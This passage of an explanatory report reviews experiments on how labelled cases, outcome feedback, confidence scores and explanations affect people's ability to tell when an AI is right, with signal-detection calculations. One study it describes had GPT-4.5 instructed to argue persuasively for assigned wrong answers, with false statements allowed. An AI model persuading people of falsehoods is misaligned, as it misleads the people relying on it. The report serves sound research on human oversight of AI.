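The studies also used different comparisons. Casolin and colleagues compared showing similar photographs with showing the AI's suggestion alone, a condition the first study didn't include. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first study who saw similar cases kept 24 of their 38 right answers (63%), a lower share than any in the bird study. This is partly because they made the second decision later, when many no longer remembered the first. Still, labelled similar cases might also have looked harmful if the first study had compared them with the AI's answer alone.

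### Why a similar case can mislead

The invented AI from the start of this report always diagnoses a collapsed lung on films taken after surgery, and it was right on four of eight such films. Suppose it makes the same diagnosis for a new post-surgery film, and the interface shows the doctor two similar past films.

If the interface picks confirmed cases of the diagnosis the AI has just made, both films will come from the four it got right. The doctor will always see two examples that support the AI, although it does no better than a coin toss on surgical films. Solomon and colleagues showed physicians example films of this kind. If the interface instead picks two of the eight films at random and shows both answers, the chance that the AI was right on both is 4/8 × 3/7, or 21%, so the doctor will see at least one false alarm 79% of the time. A count of four right out of eight would be more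 informative than either pair.

Choosing the most similar cases can make the problem worse. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that they weren't expected to know. The AI had misread half of the 36 digits. Next to each digit, people saw three examples of the digit the AI had predicted, but not the AI's answers to those examples. One group saw the closest matches and the other saw typical examples.

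People who saw typical examples were better at spotting the AI's errors. They rated its wrong answers 2.49 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.83 in the other group, while both groups rated its right answers at about 4.3. If the AI mistakes an oddly written 4 for another digit, the closest examples of that digit will probably be odd ones that look like the 4. Typical examples of that digit make the mismatch easier to see. They help people check the answer, as the drawn route does in a maze, but they don't show how often the AI makes this mistake.

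True answers alone may not be enough either. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, asked people with a background in law or administration to check claims against confidentiality agreements. In three of the conditions, they had the AI's answer and its confidence, and received feedback after each decision:

| Additional help | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
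|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Three influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The display showed the training examples with labels and highlighted words but without the AI's answers, so people couldn't see from them where the AI had made errors. The percentages in the last column seem to be based on fewer than 30 decisions each, so they are weak evidence that the explanations did harm. But nothing in them suggests that the examples helped people catch mistakes.

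The four displays of past cases therefore differed in what people could learn from them:

| Study | Cases shown | True answers shown | AI's answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two most similar | Yes | Yes |
| Casolin and colleagues | Two most similar | No | No |
| Ford and Keane | Three from the category the AI chose | Only through the choice of category | No |
| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Three most influential | Yes | No |

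In a small follow-up to the contract study, the researchers warned participants that the AI was probably wrong. Participants often still found the highlighted words useful, because the highlights marked the relevant part of the agreement. The AI had apparently found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and the fact-checking assistant may have done the same with its quotations.

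## Feedback on whether the AI was right, with no explanation

Similar past cases seem to help most when they show both the true answer and the AI's, but most experiments combine true answers with some other kind of help. Three experiments from 2026 come closer to testing true answers alone. Participants saw the true answers or were told whether the AI was right, but didn't see which words or pixels had influenced it. None of the three compared this feedback with explanations, although an experiment from 2024 did.

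### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and its confidence, from 0% to 100%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out if their judgement was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right half the time by design, and only its confidence gave any clue to when it was right.

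The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four confidence patterns:

| Pattern | Typical confidence, AI right | Typical confidence, AI wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reverse | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

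Even the standard pattern took some learning, because the confidence scores were more informative than they looked. Judging by the distributions used to generate the scores, an answer with 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time.

People learned the standard, overconfident and underconfident patterns well. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. People shown the reverse pattern learned it only partly, and 44% of them got no more than 60% of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. The 60% threshold is a lenient test of learning, since someone tossing a coin would exceed it about 13% of the time.

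Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers that change after every trial:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence.

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is the weight she gives to the AI's confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to her surprise, the gap between the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and the probability she had given to the AI being right. The change in *w* also depends on the log-odds of the AI's confidence, so a trial with 50% confidence changes only *b*.

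A typical participant started with a *b* of about 0.6 and a *w* of about 0.7, so when the AI gave 90% confidence, she expected it to be right 89% of the time. Suppose it was wrong, and she learned at the average rates for the overconfident pattern (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*). This mistake would mainly lower her trust in general, with *b* falling to 0.19 and *w* to 0.60. She would then expect the AI to be right 82% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and 55% of the time, down from 65%, when it gives 50% confidence.

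To master the reverse pattern, she would have to push *w* below zero. People who managed this ended with an average *w* of about −2.2, so they trusted the AI less when it was more confident. The others ended with an average close to zero. They had stopped trusting the AI more when it was confident but hadn't started trusting it less.

People in this experiment learned only about the AI, because there was nothing to learn about the dots. The experiment had no group without feedback, but people in such a group could at most have noticed that the scores formed two clusters, without learning which cluster went with right answers.

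The result fits the earlier finding that 50 rounds of practice with feedback helped people predict an image question-answering model. But the dots were a much easier case, because the AI's confidence was a far better guide to whether it was right than the image model's confidence was. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell whether its answer was right 97% of the time.

### Four wrong answers in a row

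People might notice that a conversational assistant is unreliable even without feedback, because it gives reasons for its answers and so provides more to judge than a confidence score does. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people mostly didn't act on what they noticed.

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, participants answered the question again and saw the correct answer. The fifth conversation was about a question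 they had been unsure of, and GPT-4.5 always argued against their original answer. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 other undergraduates but gave no feedback.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

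Without feedback, people lost more of their calibration than Jones and colleagues had predicted. The gap between the always-right and always-wrong assistants disappeared, a significant reduction. The researchers had expected the assistant's record to matter less, but they thought some of the gap would remain because people would notice contradictions or implausible claims.

People did resist some false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, the always-right version persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong version 53%. Afterwards, they also rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often, but doubting one claim didn't make them more wary of the next.

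People could have learned more from the feedback. When a question has only two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other option. Yet after seeing the assistant make four errors in four conversations, 61% of people still adopted its answer, although they were so unsure of their own answers to these questions that about 40% might have switched by chance. Few people seem to have used the assistant's errors to choose the opposite answer. Many similarly failed to adjust for the reversed confidence scores.

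Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. Each person's final question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had conversations with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

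| Share who gave up their right answer | Feedback, always right before | Feedback, always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Hint only | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

The people who received hints and feedback had, in effect, studied four labelled cases with no explanation. Unlike people without feedback, they responded to the AI's record.

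The feedback could also do harm. After four conversations in which the assistant was right, 67% of people with feedback let it talk them out of a right answer in the fifth, compared with 38% of those without. They had learned to trust the assistant from its four successes, and the feedback had given them no warning that it would be wrong in the fifth conversation. The faultless examples in the hotel-review tutorials had the same weakness.

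People could learn only the assistant's overall track record, because its errors didn't depend on the topic. The experiment therefore shows that seeing the true answers can change how much people trust an AI, but not that it helps them work out which questions the AI gets wrong. Everyone who got feedback saw the true answers, whichever assistant they had, so learning physics from the feedback can't explain the effect of the track record.

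Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but this comparison doesn't test explanations. The assistant's job was to persuade people, and its instructions allowed it to make false statements.

### True answers first, AI predictions afterwards

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, gave people true answers and AI predictions at different times. They showed 300 novices images of white blood cells and asked for the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that is a sign of cancer when there are too many of them. Participants first looked at 40 labelled examples and then went through three phases:

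| Phase | Images | What participants saw after each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | The true cell type |
| 2 | 100 | The AI's prediction |
| 3 | 180 | Nothing |

The AI was about 94% accurate, and participants knew this. In phase 2, a third of them saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another third saw recalibrated probabilities that matched its accuracy, mostly below 10% or above 90%. The rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

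People are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cells to which they give an 80% probability really are blasts. The researchers grouped each person's judgements by the probability given and calculated

calibration error = average of (probability given − actual share of blasts)².

| AI display in phase 2 | Calibration error, phase 1 | Calibration error, phase 3 | Accuracy, phase 1 | Accuracy, phase 3 |
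|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70.3% | 73.9% |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | 0.068 | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Category only | 0.067 | 0.067 | 67.3% | 69.9% |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, although its own calibration error (0.036) was much larger than that of the recalibrated display (0.005).

AI advice can change a novice's calibration without making her better at telling cells apart. Suppose she classifies 70% of cells correctly and always gives either a 90% or a 10% chance that a cell is a blast. Of the cells she rates at 90%, only 70% are blasts, so her calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. If a cautious AI leads her to answer 80% or 20% instead, her error falls to 0.01. If she copies the certainty of a well-calibrated AI and answers 94% or 6%, her error rises to about 0.058, because the AI is right 94% of the time and she is still right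 only 70% of the time.

The participants seem to have become more cautious in this general way. Their accuracy rose by three or four points whichever display they saw, with no reliable differences between the groups. To check whether people had also learned which cells deserved more doubt, the researchers statistically removed each person's general tendency to be too certain. After this adjustment, the judgements had become only slightly more informative, by about the same amount in all three groups.

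In phase 1, people could learn from the true answers what a blast looks like, but nothing about the AI, because they hadn't seen its predictions yet. In phase 2, they could see how certain the AI was but not when it was wrong, except perhaps on 20 cells that appeared in every phase. Phase 3 tested their judgement without the AI. The experiment therefore measured how well people did the task and how certain they were, not whether they knew when to rely on the AI. It also can't show how much the true answers helped, because everyone received them.

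Hegeman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which showing people the true answers did not improve their calibration. In the dot experiment, however, feedback greatly improved people's reading of the AI's confidence. This may be because the AI's scores took only 11 values, so people could see what usually followed each one. A person's own certainty about a cell is vaguer and harder to match with results.

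### Feedback and explanations in the same experiment

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) varied feedback and explanations separately. In two experiments, a total of 1,511 people estimated how likely couples who had met through speed dating were to want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing one from an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. In three of the six conditions, participants received feedback by seeing the real outcome after each revised estimate.

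The researchers measured trust as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who moves their estimate from 40% to 60% when the AI gives 80% has given its advice a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the charts had smaller, unreliable effects. Feedback also made people's estimates slightly more accurate, but the gain was statistically significant in only one experiment. The charts produced no significant gain in either.

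One reason for the small gain is that feedback made people overreact. They went beyond the AI's estimate on 21% of occasions, up from 8% without feedback, and moved away from it on 7%, up from 3%. They were especially likely to go against the AI when following its advice had made an earlier estimate worse. But the outcome of a single date is weak evidence about an AI that gives probabilities. If it gives a couple a 70% chance and they decline, the estimate may still have been right.

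Feedback might also make explanations more useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to people and AI each working alone. Only ten had conditions in which people learned the correct answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better by a similar amount, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

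None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so this pattern could reflect other differences between the studies. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both the charts and the feedback, and found no sign that the charts worked better with feedback.

### When the true answer comes late or never

People in these experiments learned the true answers within moments. Jones and colleagues point out that this is unusual outside the laboratory. It may take years to learn whether financial or career advice was right. A job application may be rejected for many reasons besides the AI's advice, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

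People may learn little from experience without feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received AI recommendations but no feedback, and showed no overall sign of learning as they went along. Delayed results can also mislead. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. They made a decision every minute in games that lasted up to seven minutes. After a bad result, they often changed decisions that had little to do with it, or blamed the wrong adviser. No group received immediate feedback for comparison, so the delay may not have been the only cause.

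Feedback can be slow in breast screening. *Interval cancers* are those that screening did not detect and that are found before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) also counts those found within two years of the last scheduled screening. A radiologist who agrees with an AI that a mammogram is clear may therefore wait two years to learn that both were wrong, if she hears about it at all. False alarms come to light much sooner because recalled women have further tests, so her everyday experience will teach her more about the AI's false alarms than about its misses.

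A hospital can avoid the wait by running the AI on old images with known outcomes. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* applied two AI models to 130,031 mammograms taken at a Norwegian hospital between 2008 and 2018. The archive included 739 cancers found at screening and 208 interval cancers. One sample was meant to contain mammograms that the AI had rated as high-risk although there was no cancer. To confirm the absence of cancer, the study required two later negative screening rounds and up to six years of follow-up.

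This rule leaves out women who did not come back for later rounds, so the cases may not be fully typical. But once someone has assembled them, a radiologist can work through dozens in an afternoon and see the true answer straight after each judgement.

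## What could produce the gain: five accounts compared

Suppose a radiologist has worked through several dozen archived films, seeing the true diagnosis and the AI's answer for each, and now makes better use of the AI. She may have stopped assuming that it detects the same features she does (belief projection). She may remember the films it got wrong and distrust it on similar ones, or she may distrust it more on all films. She may have become better at reading X-rays. Or she may have remembered the lesson because she had to commit to a decision on every film and describe the AI's weaknesses in her own words.

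All of these could happen at once, but they call for different training. If people only learn to be more suspicious, a one-line warning would be much cheaper than an afternoon with old films. If they mainly learn to read X-rays, films without the AI's answers would do just as well. The accounts also make different predictions:

| Account | Do people get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones? | What else should happen |
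|---|---|---|
| Less belief projection | Only if they have something better than their own view to go on | Predictions change most on cases that people find easy |
| Memory of similar cases | Yes, on cases like those they studied | No gain on new kinds of case |
| General scepticism | No | People reject more good advice as well as more bad advice |
| Learning the task | Yes, if they can see the AI's answer and check it | The gain remains when they work alone or with a different AI |
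| Answering and writing rules | Yes, if the lesson they wrote down was right | People who only read the same cases remember less |

### Suspicion can look like understanding

Anyone who suspects the AI more often will catch more of its errors, so general scepticism is easy to mistake for understanding. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

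The theory assumes that each case leaves a person with an impression of how likely the AI is to be right. Her impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a higher one for cases the AI gets right and a lower one for cases it gets wrong. She expects a right answer whenever her impression is above some cut-off. The distance between the curves, called *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart. The position of the cut-off, *c*, measures her general leaning:

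*d*′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

A person scores a hit when she expects the AI to be right and it is, so her hit rate is the same as her sensitivity. She makes a false alarm when she expects the AI to be right and it is wrong, so her false-alarm rate is 100% minus her specificity. Z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If *d*′ is 0, she can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones at all. If *c* is negative, she leans towards expecting right answers.

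The same formulas work for taking advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, and uses only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

In the experiment with barns and flagpoles, people who saw both examples and saliency maps predicted more of the classifier's errors than people without help, but fewer of its correct answers. The group averages that Yang and colleagues report give these results:

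| | No help | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% − 32.5% = 67.5% | 100% − 44.0% = 56.0% |
| Z(hit rate) | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Z(false-alarm rate) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| *d*′ | 1.05 − 0.45 = 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| *c* | −½ × 1.50 = −0.75 | −½ × 0.95 = −0.48 |

Discrimination (*d*′) hardly improved, while the tendency to expect a correct answer (*c*) fell by about a third. If *d*′ had stayed at 0.60 and only *c* had moved, sensitivity would have been 78% and specificity 43%. People with the examples and maps scored 79% and 44%. A general increase in suspicion could have produced those scores, but random guessing couldn't have.

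The calculation is approximate because it uses group averages. If two people both have a *d*′ of 1, but one is very trusting (*c* = −1) and the other very suspicious (*c* = 1), their average hit rate is 62% and their average false-alarm rate is 38%, which gives a *d*′ of only 0.62. People with the examples and maps varied more than people without them, so averaging may have hidden some improvement in *d*′. Judging by the published margins of error, the true change in *d*′ could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The change in *c* is too large to be chance.

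Less belief projection would also lower *c*, because people who stop assuming that the classifier sees a barn will expect the correct answer less often. Without maps, people were much more likely to expect a correct answer when they knew the categories well, and the maps weakened that link. This favours reduced projection over general scepticism, because the link should have stayed about as strong if suspicion had risen equally for every photograph.

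But that evidence is about maps. The example photographs in this experiment didn't show the classifier's answers, and they made no significant difference by themselves. In the pneumothorax study, labelled cases that did show the AI's errors don't seem to have stopped the residents from projecting. They mostly went on certifying the detector when they agreed with it, even though they had studied at least 16 of its mistakes.

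### Warier after seeing errors

Seeing an AI make mistakes makes people more cautious. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on further ones, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

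This looks like general scepticism, but the main analysis averaged each person's bids over simple and complex diagrams. Someone who had become wary only of complex diagrams would therefore look the same as someone who had become slightly wary of everything. The reaction was also mild. When an AI's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, a chance at 50 cents loses 20 cents of its value, yet bids fell by only six. (The comparison is rough, because success also depended on how well people wrote their instructions to the tool.)

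General scepticism can't explain the experiment with coloured dots, in which people learned from feedback what an AI's confidence scores meant. Li and Steyvers report hit and false-alarm rates for the first and last ten trials, which give:

| Confidence pattern | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, early | 72% | 48% | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| Standard, late | 90% | 18% | 2.20 | −0.18 |
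| Reverse, early | 51% | 68% | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Reverse, late | 73% | 35% | 1.00 | −0.11 |

Discrimination improved greatly, while the general leaning hardly changed. With the reverse pattern, *d*′ was negative at first because people trusted the AI more when it was wrong. Learning the task can't account for these gains, since there was nothing to learn about the dots. People had to learn what high and low confidence meant, and it would not have been enough to stop projecting their own view onto the AI. So feedback can teach people when an AI is right, at least if one number on the screen carries nearly all the information.

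Scepticism also predicts that people will use the AI less after training, but in the traffic-light study they used it more.

### Remembering where the AI failed

Mozannar and colleagues built their training on the idea that people recall similar cases and apply the lessons from them. The clearest support comes from the study by Chen and colleagues in which people saw two similar past cases beside each new one. When the AI had got both wrong, people nearly always overrode it. But the cases were on the screen, so people didn't have to remember them or decide which were similar.

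The HotpotQA experiment is a harder test, and its results fit the account poorly. A perfect learner could have told the simulated AI's right answers from its wrong ones every time. The taught group's deferral rates (about 60% when the AI would be right and 51% when it would be wrong) give a *d*′ of only about 0.23. Even among people who had written the correct rules, *d*′ was about 0.35.

If people learn from similar cases, training should help on the topics they studied and make no difference on others. The test included a few questions on two topics that the nine training cases hadn't covered:

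| Average F1 | Taught group | Untaught group |
|---|---|---|
| Studied topics, all questions | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| New topics, all questions | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Studied topics, questions people kept | 63.7 | 54.4 |
| New topics, questions people kept | 96.1 | 85.0 |

The taught group's lead on the questions people answered themselves was about as large on new topics (11 points) as on the topics it had studied (9 points). Lessons about particular topics can't explain the lead on new ones. However, the figures for new topics are imprecise, with margins of error of up to 11.5 points. The untaught group may also have left its easiest questions to the AI after seeing the AI's answers, which would give the taught group a lead on both kinds of topic.

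People's general beliefs about AI may also make it harder for them to learn when to rely on it. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people kept expecting an AI's abilities in different subjects to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. Someone with that expectation who learns that an AI is unreliable on one topic may become sceptical of it in general.

The similarity account seems to work best when the resemblance is obvious. A radiologist can see at once that an X-ray shows a lung after surgery, and one or two participants in the pneumothorax study apparently used that pattern to refuse approval. But a crowdworker reading a passage about a movie based on a golf book has to guess which lesson applies.

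### Getting better at the task itself

In the hotel-review study, ten random labelled cases made people more accurate even when they worked without the AI, so they had learned something about fake reviews, whether or not they had also learned about the model. Mozannar and colleagues assume that people don't improve at the task itself, because they designed their method for experts whose skill is already fixed. But their participants were crowdworkers, who may well have improved.

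Better task skills can also be mistaken for a better understanding of the AI. Dr Weiss, the invented radiologist who reads every film perfectly, can tell whether the AI is right by comparing its answer with her own. Most participants in the pneumothorax study did the same, but were less skilled at reading films. If labelled cases had improved that skill, participants would have judged more accurately whether the detector was right, and would have done so with any other detector too.

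Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured people's skill at a task separately from their general leaning toward one answer. The 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, and others had various kinds of support from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Everyone judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without. Their ability to tell real themes from false ones, measured as *d*′, rose between the two rounds in every group, including the one with no AI, so the gain looks like the result of ordinary practice.

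The AI's recommendations led people to accept a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI did. The groups were about equally accurate overall, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

Labelled examples can improve people's skill without making them much more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), an expert gave 32 US government analysts a half-hour lesson, using 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real photographs to point out signs such as malformed hands, waxy textures and garbled text. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it. Their *d*′ for telling real from generated images rose by 0.36, a significant gain, while their response bias, *c*, moved only slightly towards calling images fake. Several earlier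 courses had made people worse at recognising real photographs. In one, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on generated faces but fell by 5 points on real ones.

In Kamali and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by an average of about 5.5 points after the lesson, with gains of about 8 points on generated images and 3 on real ones. They report a gain of 9 points and attribute it mainly to real photographs, but their method doesn't support this. Half of the analysts saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The 9-point figure is the difference between the two halves' gains, which mostly reflects which set was easier. The average of the two gains is a better estimate of the lesson's effect. The signal detection results don't have this problem, because they average over the two orders. But every analyst took the lesson, so practice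 could still explain some of the gain.

The lesson also combined examples with explanations, as the hotel-review tutorials did. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a written checklist without examples or feedback produced no significant improvement, which suggests that the examples matter.

### Answering first and writing rules

The last account attributes the gain to how people study the cases. Committing to an answer may make the correction more memorable, and writing a rule forces people to decide what a case has in common with others. Both taught groups in the HotpotQA experiment did these things, so comparing the groups can't show whether either activity helped. The rules also stayed on the screen during the test, so people's scores are weak evidence of how much they remembered.

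Self-explanation is hard to remove from an experiment. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, that experimental procedures tacitly make people explain the AI to themselves. A radiologist who has to give a reason for each certification does this even when the screen shows only a saliency map. If self-explanation helps, it will help the comparison group too, and the experiment will understate what the cases or explanations would add in ordinary work.

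Education researchers have tested these ingredients much more thoroughly. The Learning Scientists' web article *Worked Examples* describes the usual design. One group of students alternates between studying worked examples and solving problems, while another only solves problems. Both groups then take the same test.

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 such studies, from primary school to university. Students who had worked examples did 0.48 standard deviations better on average, which would put the average student with examples ahead of about 68% of those without. According to Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022), in a poster with the same title, the usual explanation is that students can focus on the important features of a problem and the steps of its solution.

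That result counts somewhat against the idea that people must answer every case themselves, because students learned more when they could read some of the solutions. Most training on when to rely on AI makes people answer every case first, and few experiments have tested whether reading solutions would work as well.

Students given self-explanation prompts have to say why each step in a worked example is correct. This should help by making them connect the procedure to the idea behind it, but Barbieri and colleagues found smaller gains in studies that used prompts than in those that didn't. They conclude that adding prompts may not be worthwhile. The studies may also have differed in their students or material, so the comparison doesn't prove that the prompts did harm.

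Barbieri and colleagues also compared correct examples with incorrect ones, which show a mistake for students to find or explain. Correct examples alone produced larger gains than incorrect examples or a mixture of both. Again, the comparison is between different studies, and some of the trials are weak. The What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses education research for the US government, reviewed a randomised trial by Barbieri and Booth in *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026). The trial had results from 81 eighth-graders, and the clearinghouse accepted it only with reservations because many students had dropped out.

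Worked examples and other guidance that help beginners can also become useless or even harmful to people who already know the material. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The analysts in the study by Kamali and colleagues showed a milder version. Those with no professional experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 percentage points from the lesson, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. However, each group had only about ten people, and the first group had more room to improve because it started well behind the others.

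### What carries over from the classroom

The findings about worked examples should carry over best to learning the task. A radiology student who studies films with confirmed diagnoses learns what a collapsed lung looks like, and that won't change when the hospital buys a new detector. The findings should carry over less well to learning where the detector fails, because the next update may change that, whereas a method such as multiplying two probabilities stays the same.

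The advantage of correct examples in maths lessons probably doesn't extend to teaching people when to rely on an AI. Maths students need to learn the correct method, and a wrong solution can distract them from it, but people deciding whether to rely on an AI need to learn about its mistakes. If the examples include no mistakes, feedback can mislead people, as it did when Jones and colleagues gave them an assistant that was right four times and then wrong. Wrong answers can still cause confusion, though. A beginner might remember the AI's wrong diagnosis from a labelled case instead of the right one, so the screen should make clear which is which.

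Asking people to explain an AI's errors can lead to made-up explanations. An error may have no reason that a person could find by looking at the case, but people tend to come up with one anyway, like the students who invented theories about why "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review. The risk is smaller in maths, where every step in a correct solution has a reason and a teacher can check whether the student has found it. If people write their own rules, as they did in the HotpotQA experiment, somebody should check those rules against the AI's record before people rely on them.

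An experienced radiologist has little to gain from more examples of collapsed lungs, but she may know no more than a student about where the AI fails. Her training cases should therefore focus on the AI's errors, especially on films she would find easy, because belief projection is most likely to mislead her there. Her experience won't necessarily protect her from leaning on the AI. In the word puzzles, people who knew more about the task had a higher *d*′, but the AI's recommendations shifted their standard of evidence just as much.

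How much people can learn about an AI also depends on the kind of errors it makes. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well an AI's abilities match people's expectations and how clearly people can see what those abilities are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but nobody misjudges it, because its limits are obvious. An AI that failed whenever a label contained an unusual character would be much harder to learn about, even if it made no more mistakes than an AI with obvious limits. If an AI's errors were random, labelled cases could teach people only how often it was wrong, and therefore how suspicious to be of its advice in general.
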